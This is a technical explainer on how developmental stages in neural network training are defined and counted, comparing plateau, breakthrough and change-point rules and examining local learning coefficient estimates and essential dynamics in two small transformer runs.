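# How a developmental stage in neural network training is defined, and how the definition changes the number of stages found

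## What a developmental stage is and what must be chosen before stages can be counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set step by step during training. At each step, the training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, called the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is ln 5,000, or about 8.5, if the model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 5,000, and about 0.7 if it gives the correct token a probability of one half.

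To study a training run, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters after a given number of steps. They load the checkpoints in order, measure something on each, and plot the results against training time. The time axis is usually logarithmic, because networks change fast at first and slowly later. On such an axis, the interval from step 100 to step 1,000 is as wide as the one from step 5,000 to step 50,000.

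These curves often have fast and slow parts, which suggests dividing training into developmental stages, and there are practical reasons to do so. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that most attempts to explain language models examine only the finished network, although some facts are visible only during training. They trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and found a brief window in which some of its attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) came to focus on grammatically related words. Scores on a grammar test rose afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the attention pattern during training, the later gain in grammar did not appear. The order of the two events, which cannot be seen in the final model, was evidence about which depended on the other.

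Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, take the idea of a stage from biology, where cells of one type pass through the same recognizable stages even though no two cells are alike. Training runs also differ in detail, because the starting parameters and batch order are random. Informally, they treat a stage as a distinct period whose patterns of change, organization and function differ in kind from those of other periods.

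The informal definition doesn't determine the number of stages, because it sets no minimum length and leaves open which patterns matter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) divides its runs into three regimes, the middle one lasting only about twenty steps, from step 230 to step 250. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, also find three phases in Pythia, a family of public language models, but the last phase takes up more than 95 percent of the training data. Both divisions satisfy the definition, as would many other divisions of the same runs.

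### Two example runs

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, and published the settings in enough detail to make both runs useful test cases.

The network in the two-layer language run has 3,355,016 parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feed-forward layers of a standard transformer. It has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Training on the Pile, a large public collection of text, lasted 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or about 5 billion tokens. The group saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, for a total of 5,000, but used one every 100 steps for most of their analysis.

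During this run, the network forms an induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had studied this mechanism in 2022. For example, the tokenizer splits the surname Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first occurs, little in the text suggests that "urs" will follow "D". A previous-token head in the first layer adds a trace of "D" to the information stored at "urs". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer matches it against that trace, attends to the earlier "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. The same operation then predicts "ley". The circuit needs both heads, and the induction head must be in a later layer because it uses the previous-token head's output.

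The induction circuit is one way of doing in-context learning, which means using earlier material in the input to make better predictions without changing the parameters. The second run isolates that ability. A transformer with 51,717 parameters receives pairs of an input x and an output y, and has to predict y for a new x. The pairs in each sequence follow a linear rule that the network isn't shown, with noise added to the outputs. Every sequence has a new rule, so memorizing old rules doesn't help. Each input in the experiment consists of four numbers, but in a simpler version with single numbers and no noise, a sequence might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) and then the input 5. A network that has inferred the rule would answer about 10. Training took 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each. The loss in this run is the squared difference between the prediction and the answer.

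### Five choices behind a count

To count the stages in such a run, a researcher has to decide what to measure, which checkpoints to use, how much to smooth the measurements, where to place the boundaries between stages, and how to tell whether the resulting stages are meaningful.

The loss is the obvious quantity to measure, but there are many others. Hoogland and colleagues use the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters and so, roughly, how simple the network is. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compute fourteen statistics of the weights, such as their norms and variances, and ignore the network's outputs. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks how much better a model predicts grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones. The choice of quantity matters even when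 two quantities give the same number of stages. In the Pythia models, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the preference for correct word forms starts to rise before 100 million training tokens and levels off at 1 to 10 billion. The internal representations of the same words start to approach their final state only well after 1 billion tokens and settle after 100 billion. Each curve has three phases, but the boundaries differ. Combining the boundaries from both curves could give four boundaries, and therefore five stages, in one model.

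Checkpoint spacing limits what any rule can find. The checkpoints in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* begin at steps 100, 350 and 1,250 and grow sparser towards step 30,800. An event confined to steps 230 to 250 would fall between the first two, so a rule could at best show that something had changed by step 350. For the regression run, Hoogland and colleagues saved 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly and 90 logarithmically. The evenly spaced ones are about 5,000 steps apart, but the first boundary they report in this run comes at about step 1,000. Without the logarithmic set, they would have had almost no checkpoints near it. Researchers cannot always choose which checkpoints they have. The developers of OLMo3, another public model, have not released checkpoints from early enough in training to show the first turning point that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues see in Pythia, so its position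 in OLMo3 is a guess by analogy.

The next choice is how to smooth the measurements. They fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, so the slope of the raw curve crosses zero at many unimportant points. Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points, and take slopes from that curve. Too little smoothing leaves false boundaries, while too much removes short stages.

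Then there is the rule that places the boundaries, which always carries some threshold or setting of its own. Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus, points where the slope of the smoothed curve is zero. Since a curve may slow down almost to a stop and then go on in the same direction, they also accept points where the slope is at a local minimum and below a chosen tolerance. Chen and colleagues look for the sharpest bend. For a measured quantity f and a chosen distance Δ, their break point is the step t that maximizes

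[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the last Δ. This expression has a maximum on any curve whatever, including one where nothing much happens. It dates a breakthrough and cannot by itself count them; the two events in BERT come from applying it to two curves. Hu and colleagues fit a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of a limited number of hidden states, with a boundary wherever the state changes, and choose the number of states by a score that rewards fit and charges for complexity. All three procedures can run without human judgement once someone has fixed the settings. Hoogland and colleagues are open about this: they list checkpoint intervals, smoothing, the choice between plain and logarithmic time, and the tolerance as settings to which their boundaries are sensitive.

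After placing the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues checked whether each stage meant something by searching for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with it. They found such changes for the first four stages of the language run but nothing significant for the fifth. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a follow-up, still lists five stages and notes that the main changes in the last one remain undetermined. If a stage had to pass this check, the count for this run would be four. The check is also rather easy to pass, because so much changes early in training that a long enough list of metrics will probably contain one that moves in any given interval. Agreement among measures is better evidence, provided the measures are independent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* cites several that shift together at steps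 230 to 250, including word length, vocabulary and the statistics of correctly spelled words, but they all describe the same generated text, so one underlying change could move them all.

### A boundary at the pause or at the fast change

Most disagreements about the number of stages in a run arise from different choices about where on a curve to place a boundary. Plateau rules place it where the curve pauses, on the assumption that something has finished forming there. Breakthrough rules place it where the curve changes quickly, and so do change-point rules, which look for the moment when the statistics of a series switch from one pattern to another.

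A single S-shaped rise is enough to show the consequence. Let some score follow the curve

q(t) = 1 / (1 + (10,000/t)⁴),

where t is the training step. The score starts near 0, reaches one half at step 10,000 and ends near 1. Measured against the natural logarithm of t, its slope is 4q(1 − q), which peaks at exactly 1 at step 10,000 and has dropped to about 0.01 at steps 2,200 and 45,000. Suppose that an earlier change ends at step 2,200 and a later one begins at step 45,000, so that the whole curve is flattest at those two points. Any tolerance above a few hundredths then accepts both as plateaus. The entire rise is one stage, with a boundary at each end.

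The breakthrough formula, applied on the logarithmic axis with a small Δ, picks the point of greatest acceleration. On this curve, that point is 21 percent of the way up, where q = (3 − √3)/6, at about step 7,200. A change-point method that fits one constant level before the change and another after it places the change at the midpoint, step 10,000. Both methods make the rise a boundary between two stages, one low and one high.

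Shirin Abkenar and colleagues instead cut the rise at two turning points, and name the pieces initialization, accelerated learning and maturity plateau. They give no formula for a turning point, but if the turning points are where the rise accelerates most and where it decelerates most, the cuts fall at steps 7,200 and 13,900.

| Rule | Boundaries (step) | Stages between steps 2,200 and 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
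| Plateau | 2,200 and 45,000 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 7,200 | 2 |
| Change-point, two constant levels | 10,000 | 2 |
| Two turning points | 7,200 and 13,900 | 3 |

The network is the same in every row. The difference between the rows is easy to miss because "transition" can mean either a moment or a stretch of time. Chen and colleagues use "breakthrough", "phase transition", "break" and "emergence" interchangeably for a sudden change within a brief window, and mark it by a single step. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses the same formula but describes the step it returns as the start of a breakthrough. Hu and colleagues use "phase transition" for a period that contains a lasting inflection in the loss. A plateau rule places such a period inside a stage, while a change-point rule treats it as the boundary between two stages.

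Hoogland and colleagues justify their placement with a theory of Bayesian learning in which the favoured region of parameter space can shift quickly from one solution to another and stay put in between, so that a pause marks a settled solution. They concede that the link between this theory and ordinary training is not yet understood, and they base their case for the stages on the changes they found within them. Chen and colleagues' placement suits questions of order, such as whether an attention pattern comes before a grammatical skill, because the time when each began to rise sharply is more useful than the time when it levelled off.

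Both placements also require the curve to contain a separate rise. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that breakthroughs occur throughout training and that the overall loss conceals them, because a sum of S-curves with different timing can be smooth. The curves need to overlap only a little. If rises of the shape above follow one another, with each midpoint at 1.65 times the step number of the last, about eight fit between steps 1,000 and 50,000. Away from the two ends, the slope of their sum on the logarithmic axis varies by only about 0.2 percent in either direction. Under a plateau rule, that stretch has no pause and counts as a single stage. The breakthrough formula gives eight steps when applied to the eight parts separately, but only one when applied to their sum, near the bend where the series begins.

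## Plateaus in the loss and in the learning coefficient

The simplest plateau rule uses the loss itself. Gradient descent moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss, so it slows down wherever that slope is close to zero. The slope is zero at minima, but also at saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions. Near a saddle point, training is slow until the parameters have moved far enough along one of these directions to speed up again, so the loss curve has a long plateau followed by a sharp drop. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, describe how a network with small initial weights can pass a series of saddle points this way, growing more complex each time. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle learning.

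### A linear network with three patterns to learn

A linear network only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, which makes it simple enough for researchers to calculate its plateaus. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) credits the main result to Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 and 2019 that the strengths of the patterns in the data determine when and in what order the network learns them.

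Suppose that the task consists of several independent patterns, or modes. Each has a strength s, the factor by which a perfect network would multiply that part of the input. In a two-layer network, one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second handle the mode, so the network actually multiplies by a = uv, and the mode adds ½(s − a)² to the loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u changes at the rate v(s − a) and v at the rate u(s − a). If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

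da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This rate is close to zero when a has nearly reached s, because the network has learned the mode. It is also close to zero when a is tiny, because the gradient of each weight contains the other weight as a factor. That is the saddle. The solution is a logistic curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where a₀ is the value of a at the start. The curve reaches half its final height at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), and takes 4.39/(2s) to climb from 10 to 90 percent. The starting value appears in the first expression but not in the second. Smaller initial weights therefore postpone a rise without slowing it down, and they postpone weak modes more than strong ones.

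Take three modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and compare two starting values.

| Strength | Half-time, a₀ = 0.001 | 10–90% rise | Half-time, a₀ = 0.000001 | 10–90% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76–1.31 | 1.90 | 1.63–2.17 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35–2.45 | 3.63 | 3.08–4.18 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35–4.55 | 6.91 | 5.81–8.01 |

With the larger starting value, the second rise begins almost as soon as the first ends, and the third begins before the second is over, so the total loss never levels off. Between the first and second rises, it always falls by at least 1.8 per unit of time, which is three quarters of its top speed during the second rise. Between the second and third, its speed stays at or above nine tenths of its top speed during the third. With the smaller starting value, the loss drops from 10.5 to about 2.5, levels off, drops to about 0.5, levels off again, and then goes to zero. Its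 speed on the two plateaus falls to 0.16 and 0.03, each less than a tenth of its top speed in the drop that follows. A plateau rule with a tolerance of 0.2 finds no boundary in the first case and two in the second, so it gives one stage for the first network and three for the second.

Both networks learn the same three modes in the same order. The number of loss plateaus depends on the size of the initial weights as well as on what the network learns. It also depends on the strengths of the modes. Two modes with equal strengths and equal starting values rise together and look like a single step, however small the initial weights are.

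Modes take longer to rise in deeper networks. For three layers with equal weights, the same derivation gives da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a), and a mode takes roughly a₀^(−1/3)/s to start rising. Reducing a₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies that time by ten, but adds only 6.9/(2s) in the two-layer network. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* reports the same contrast for the time of the first departure from zero, which grows logarithmically at depth two and as a power law in deeper networks.

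For nonlinear networks, the theory covers less of training. Kumar and Haupt study saddle points at which some hidden neurons have zero input and output weights. They prove that a network starting close enough to such a point stays near it for a long time, while those neurons' weights stay small but settle on a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle point of the same kind, but they could not prove that it must. It is still an open problem whether saddle-to-saddle learning holds throughout the training of a deep network.

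### Loss plateaus in transformers

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, found a similar cause for some of the plateaus in transformer training. Their training sequences come from n-gram models, in which the probability of each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. Every sequence comes from a different n-gram model, so the transformer has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

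A k-gram estimator predicts the next token by finding earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens occurred and counting what came next. Suppose the sequence so far is a b a c a b a. The 1-gram estimator ignores order and assigns probabilities of 4/7 to a, 2/7 to b and 1/7 to c. The 2-gram estimator counts what followed each earlier a, and assigns 2/3 to b and 1/3 to c. The 3-gram estimator finds one earlier "b a", which was followed by c, so it assigns c a probability of 1. When the group trained a transformer on 4-gram sequences, the plateaus in its test loss lined up with the losses of the k-gram estimators. If the plateaus at the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram levels all count as boundaries, the run has four stages.

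The pauses come from the gradient, which is the average over sequences of the prediction error multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to each parameter. When a network has reached the 2-gram solution, both its predictions and their sensitivities depend only on the last token. The network still makes errors because earlier tokens matter too, but for any given last token these errors average to zero. The sensitivity is the same in all those cases, so the products also average to zero. As a result, no small change to a single parameter reduces the loss to first order, although much better solutions exist.

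The proof applies to a simplified two-layer transformer in which some of the matrices are fixed. The gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions near-stationary. The theorem does not establish whether training must reach them, so that part of the argument depends on the experiments.

Natural text has no such clear sequence of solutions. The two-layer language run passes close to a bigram solution, which predicts each next token from the current one alone. Around step 900, its predictions come within 0.3 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms) of the best that bigram statistics allow. But its loss has no clear plateau there or anywhere else, so a rule that accepted only clear loss plateaus would count the whole run as one stage.

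### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead look for plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC). Their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, is a revised and retitled version of the paper behind the two example runs. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameters give the same predictions.

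The LLC measures how quickly the supply of good parameters runs out as one becomes stricter about the loss. Start from a local minimum w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the LLC. In the examples that follow m is 1, so that only the power of ε matters.

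With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. Making ε sixteen times smaller makes the area sixteen times smaller, and the LLC is 1. With w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the valley is much flatter at the bottom, so the same reduction in ε leaves a quarter of the area, and the LLC is ½. With w₁²w₂⁴, it leaves half the area, and the LLC is ¼. In general, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes ½, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is therefore something like a count of the parameters in use, with a maximum of half the total number. It doesn't depend on the size of the curvature, so 100w² and w² have the same LLC.

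Exact values are out of reach for most networks, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. From the checkpoint w*, the program takes a random walk through parameter space. Each step combines a move down the gradient on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. The procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

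where L is the loss measured on n examples, E is the average over the parameters that the walk visits, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the walk prefers low loss. If the surroundings are degenerate, the walk can wander a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

For the language run, Hoogland and colleagues took 20 walks of 200 steps from each checkpoint, with nβ = 100/ln 100, or about 21.7. The whole run took about 200 hours on one A100 processor. For the regression run, they took 10 walks of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They reused the same random numbers at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother.

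The strength of the pull towards w*, written γ, affects the answer. For a single direction in which the loss rises as ½hw², the formula works out to

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

A direction contributes its full ½ to the estimate only when its curvature h is large compared with γ/(nβ). With the language run's values of nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 4.6 contributes ¼, and flatter ones contribute less. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes repeated estimates on a single trained model, with only the sampler settings changed. The estimate varied log-linearly with γ, so the paper recommends comparing LLC estimates only when the settings are the same. Comparing an estimate with the theoretical maximum is not very informative either. For the language network, that maximum is half the parameter count, or about 1.7 million, while the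 estimate rises by only about 58 over the whole run.

### Why a pause in the coefficient could be a boundary

The argument for putting boundaries at LLC plateaus comes from Bayesian learning, where one keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameters and updates it as examples come in. The total probability of a region around a minimum depends on the region's free energy, F. Low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's formula gives, to leading order,

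F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where n is now the number of examples seen, L is the loss at the minimum and λ is its LLC. The first term penalizes inaccurate solutions, and the second penalizes complex ones. As n grows, accuracy counts for more, because n grows faster than its logarithm.

A simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a more complex one a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. For the complex solution, the first term of the free energy is lower by 0.01n and the second is higher by 10 ln n. After 5,000 examples the simple solution has the lower free energy by 35, which makes it about 10¹⁵ times more probable. The two free energies are equal at about 9,100 examples, and after 15,000 the complex solution's is lower by 54. The odds change from 150 to 1 for the simple solution to 150 to 1 against it over only about 1,100 examples. Before and after this shift, nearly all the probability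 is on one solution, and the LLC of the favoured solution is constant.

Ordinary training follows a single set of parameters and computes no such distribution. To support the analogy, Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), in which gradient descent and Bayesian inference both moved abruptly between solutions and the estimated LLC jumped at the same time. They expect slower changes in larger networks, with brief pauses in between, and treat those pauses as the boundaries between stages.

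### The published stages

Hoogland and colleagues apply their plateau rule to the smoothed LLC curve. They measure its slope against the logarithm of the training step because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. The tolerance doesn't affect boundaries at peaks and troughs, where the slope crosses zero, but it does affect boundaries at pauses in a continuing rise or fall. The rule accepts only the flattest point of each pause, because otherwise one slow stretch would produce many adjacent boundaries.

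The language run has four boundaries under this rule, and so five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Accompanying change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and uses position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Forms induction heads |
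| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

The regression run also has five.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Accompanying change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in the input |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero |
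| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both trends continue |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

The signs in the LLC column show which boundaries depend on the tolerance. In the language run, the LLC turns from rising to falling at step 6,500 and back to rising at step 8,500. It rises both before and after the boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000, so those two are pauses, which depend on the tolerance. The regression run has turns at steps 40,000 and 320,000 and pauses at steps 1,000 and 126,000. If only the turns counted, each run would have three stages.

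In three of the ten stages (LM3, LR3 and LR4), the loss and the LLC both fall. These stages fall outside the case that motivates the rule, in which the network gives up simplicity to gain accuracy. By the leading terms of the free-energy formula, a solution with lower loss and lower LLC is preferable at every n, so this trade-off can't explain why the network reached it only after a more complex one. Hoogland and colleagues note that smaller terms in the formula may also play a part.

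The LLC is most clearly useful in the second half of the regression run, where the loss alone would give little reason to look for changes in the network. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 the loss falls by 0.12, less than a twentieth of its total fall, while the LLC drops by 56. Over the same period many weights in the last normalization layer go to zero, which makes the output insensitive to other parameters as well. Parameters that no longer affect the output stop contributing to the LLC, and the group conjectures that this accounts for part of the drop.

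Only two of the four boundaries in the regression run, those at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are clearly visible in the loss. Counting stages by clear loss plateaus would therefore give three for the regression run and one for the language run, while using the LLC gives five for each.

### Repeats with other random seeds

Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the order of the batches, to test whether the stages depended on the particular run. All five regression runs had the same five stages, with very little variation. All five language runs had LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into two, so the same rule gave six stages in those runs and five in the other two.

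The split may not be real. LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and the group used fewer random walks for the additional language runs, which makes the noise worse. They note that LM5 could also be subdivided in the original run, but draw no conclusion from it. The rise in the LLC during LR5, at the end of the regression run, is similarly uncertain. It totals only 3.56, while repeated estimates with different random numbers had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. There is good evidence that the LLC stopped falling at the step 320,000 boundary, but little evidence that it began to rise.

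The dip in LM3 is also small. At nβ = 21.7, a fall of 1.57 in the LLC means that the gap between the average loss along the random walk and the loss at the checkpoint shrank by about 0.07 nats. LM3 appeared with all five seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the repeats don't rule out a bias in the estimator that affects every run in the same way.

### Curvature as an alternative

Researchers have more often described the shape of the loss around a checkpoint by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. Hoogland and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all eigenvalues throughout the regression run, and report that these statistics miss three of the four LLC boundaries.

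Their explanation is that a few sharply curved directions dominate both statistics, while the LLC also depends on the flat directions. At the origin, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zero, but the first has twice the LLC of the second.

Curvature does change direction twice, though. It rises with the LLC early in LR2 but starts to fall at about step 20,000, when the LLC still has much further to rise. It turns upward again at about step 120,000, close to the LLC boundary at 126,000. Applying the plateau rule to curvature would make both turns boundaries and give the run at least three stages, with one boundary in the middle of LR2. The comparison shows that curvature and degeneracy are different quantities, but not which of them divides the run correctly.

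### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is almost never at one, since gradient descent would stop there. The estimator still returns a number at other points, but that number may not mean what it would at a minimum.

A short calculation gives an idea of the possible error. Suppose that around the checkpoint the loss is simply a slope of steepness g. The random walk drifts downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint balances the slope, so the average loss along it is lower than at the start. The formula then gives

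λ̂ = −(nβg)²/γ,

a negative value, where a true LLC is always positive. With the settings of the language run, a slope of 0.58 subtracts 1.57 from the estimate, which is the entire dip in LM3. The dip would be an artefact of this kind if the slope grew by about that much between steps 6,500 and 8,500. It probably didn't. The loss was falling by 2.2 per 10,000 steps on average in LM2 and by 0.9 in LM3, which suggests that the slope was getting smaller, and a shrinking slope pushes the estimate up. This is only a rough guide, because the speed of training also depends on the learning rate.

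Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and answer it mostly with empirical evidence. Edmund Lau and colleagues, who introduced the estimator, had found that it recovers the correct value at parameters reached by training, even if these aren't exact minima. The autoencoder experiments had produced sensible estimates throughout training, and in both example runs the estimates were stable as long as the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues also suggest that the estimator might be measuring a different landscape from the true loss, one where the current parameters are at a stationary point, but they leave the theory to future work.

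*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) takes up that suggestion. It splits the distribution of token sequences into patterns ordered by strength and proves that, under certain assumptions, removing the weakest patterns from the data hardly changes the LLC estimate. The estimate would then describe the loss on a simplified version of the data. A network that has learned the strong patterns but not the weak ones could be close to a minimum of that simplified loss while its loss on the real data is still falling. On this account, a plateau in the LLC means that the network has finished learning the patterns strong enough to affect the estimate at the sampler's current settings.

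The assumptions may be too strict for real networks. At the settings used in recent experiments on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the theorem requires the curvature of the loss to stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the nearest figure they cite is about 150, for a small image network. Doubling γ and halving nβ would raise the limit to 120. They call their account more reasonable than the previous one but say it doesn't completely resolve the question.

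### How reliable the estimates are

Even at a true minimum, the random walk may mismeasure the LLC. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks, whose exact LLC can be calculated. The largest had about 100 million parameters. No existing theorem guarantees that the methods work on deep linear networks. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster whenever N exceeds 1.

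Plain SGLD, the method behind the stage tables, did worse than its newer variants. It was sensitive to the step size, and at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its estimates diverged. On attention heads in a four-layer language model, it could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without an obvious sign of error. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when the step size was too large. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also reports a preference for this variant after a similar test against known values.

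For counting stages, the shape of the LLC curve matters more than its absolute values. But Hitchcock and Hoogland also found that plain SGLD consistently underestimates the LLC at the most degenerate parameters, while it is accurate at less degenerate ones. Because the error depends on degeneracy, it can change the shape of the curve. If a network does become more degenerate during LM3, SGLD could exaggerate the fall in the LLC.

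Such a distortion affects the two kinds of boundary differently. If a higher LLC always gets a higher estimate, every peak and trough stays at the same step. A pause in a rising curve can still be affected, because stretching or squeezing the vertical scale changes the slope there and can move it across the tolerance. The turns at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are therefore more reliable than the pauses at 900 and 17,000, provided that the estimates keep the true order. Plain SGLD also preserved the order less reliably than the better variants.

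Careful calibration is part of the remedy. Hoogland and colleagues tuned their settings on final checkpoints and then checked them on a sample of earlier ones, since settings that work at the end of training can produce divergent estimates earlier. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a search for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. The requirements in *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) are stricter. For each task, the calibration tries 25 combinations of settings and accepts one only if four independent walks give closely matching estimates and each yields at least 25 effectively independent samples. A run with about nine times as many steps then checks whether the estimate has levelled off, and readings that fail this test don't count as results. The paper's standard procedure uses 4,400 steps per estimate,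 in walks of 1,100 steps. The language run used almost as many steps per checkpoint, 4,000, but in walks of only 200 steps, so each walk had much less time to explore the surroundings of the checkpoint.

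## Turning points in the path of a model's outputs

The LLC describes the surroundings of a checkpoint in parameter space. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues paired it with a second method, which tracks the network's outputs rather than its parameters. They call it essential dynamics, a name from molecular dynamics, where researchers use the same technique to study moving proteins. They use it to find times when the outputs begin to change in a different direction, whereas the LLC rule identifies times when a quantity stops changing.

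### From outputs to a curve

The researcher runs the network on the same fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint and joins the outputs from each checkpoint into one list. A list of s numbers is a point in a space with s dimensions, so the successive checkpoints trace a path through that space. For example, with two inputs and one output number for each, the path would be two-dimensional and could be drawn on a flat graph.

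Real lists are too long to plot, so the next step is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Hoogland and colleagues kept three components, which account for 56, 15 and 7 percent of the variance in the language run and 65, 8 and 5 percent in the regression run.

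Each checkpoint now has three coordinates, called scores. The researcher smooths each score over time by averaging it across neighbouring checkpoints, giving the nearest ones the most weight. In the language run, the width of this average roughly tripled between the start and step 30,000. The smoothed scores form a curve in three dimensions, which the researcher views in three flat plots, one for each pair of components.

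### Circles, vertices and cusps

The osculating circle at a point on a plane curve is the circle that best fits the curve near that point. It is small where the curve bends sharply and large where the curve is nearly straight. As the point moves along the curve, the circle's centre traces a second curve, called the evolute.

A vertex is a point where the circle fits unusually well, so that for a while the curve almost orbits a fixed centre. The parabola (t, 1 − t²) has one at its top, (0, 1), where the osculating circle has centre (0, ½) and radius ½. The squared distance from that centre to the curve is

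t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴.

At t = 0.1, the squared distance from the curve to the centre of its osculating circle at t = 0 differs from ¼ by only 0.0001. The first three derivatives of this squared distance are zero at t = 0, whereas at an ordinary point of a curve only the first two are. As t changes, the centre of the osculating circle traces the path (−4t³, ½ − 3t²), called the evolute, which has a sharp point at t = 0. Every ordinary vertex produces such a point on the evolute, which makes vertices easier to find in a plot.

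A cusp is a sharp point on a curve, where motion along the curve stops and resumes in a different direction. Hoogland and colleagues treat a cusp as the limiting case of a vertex, in which the radius of the vertex's circle shrinks to zero and the circle's centre is the cusp itself.

### Forms

A turn in only one plot could easily be an accident of smoothing or of the chosen projection, so the group did not interpret such turns. They looked instead for forms, each consisting of a training step and a point in the three-dimensional space. At that step, all three plots must have a vertex or a cusp, and the centres in the three plots must be projections of that point. For example, the plots of component 1 against component 2 and component 1 against component 3 both give the centre a coordinate along component 1, and the two values must agree.

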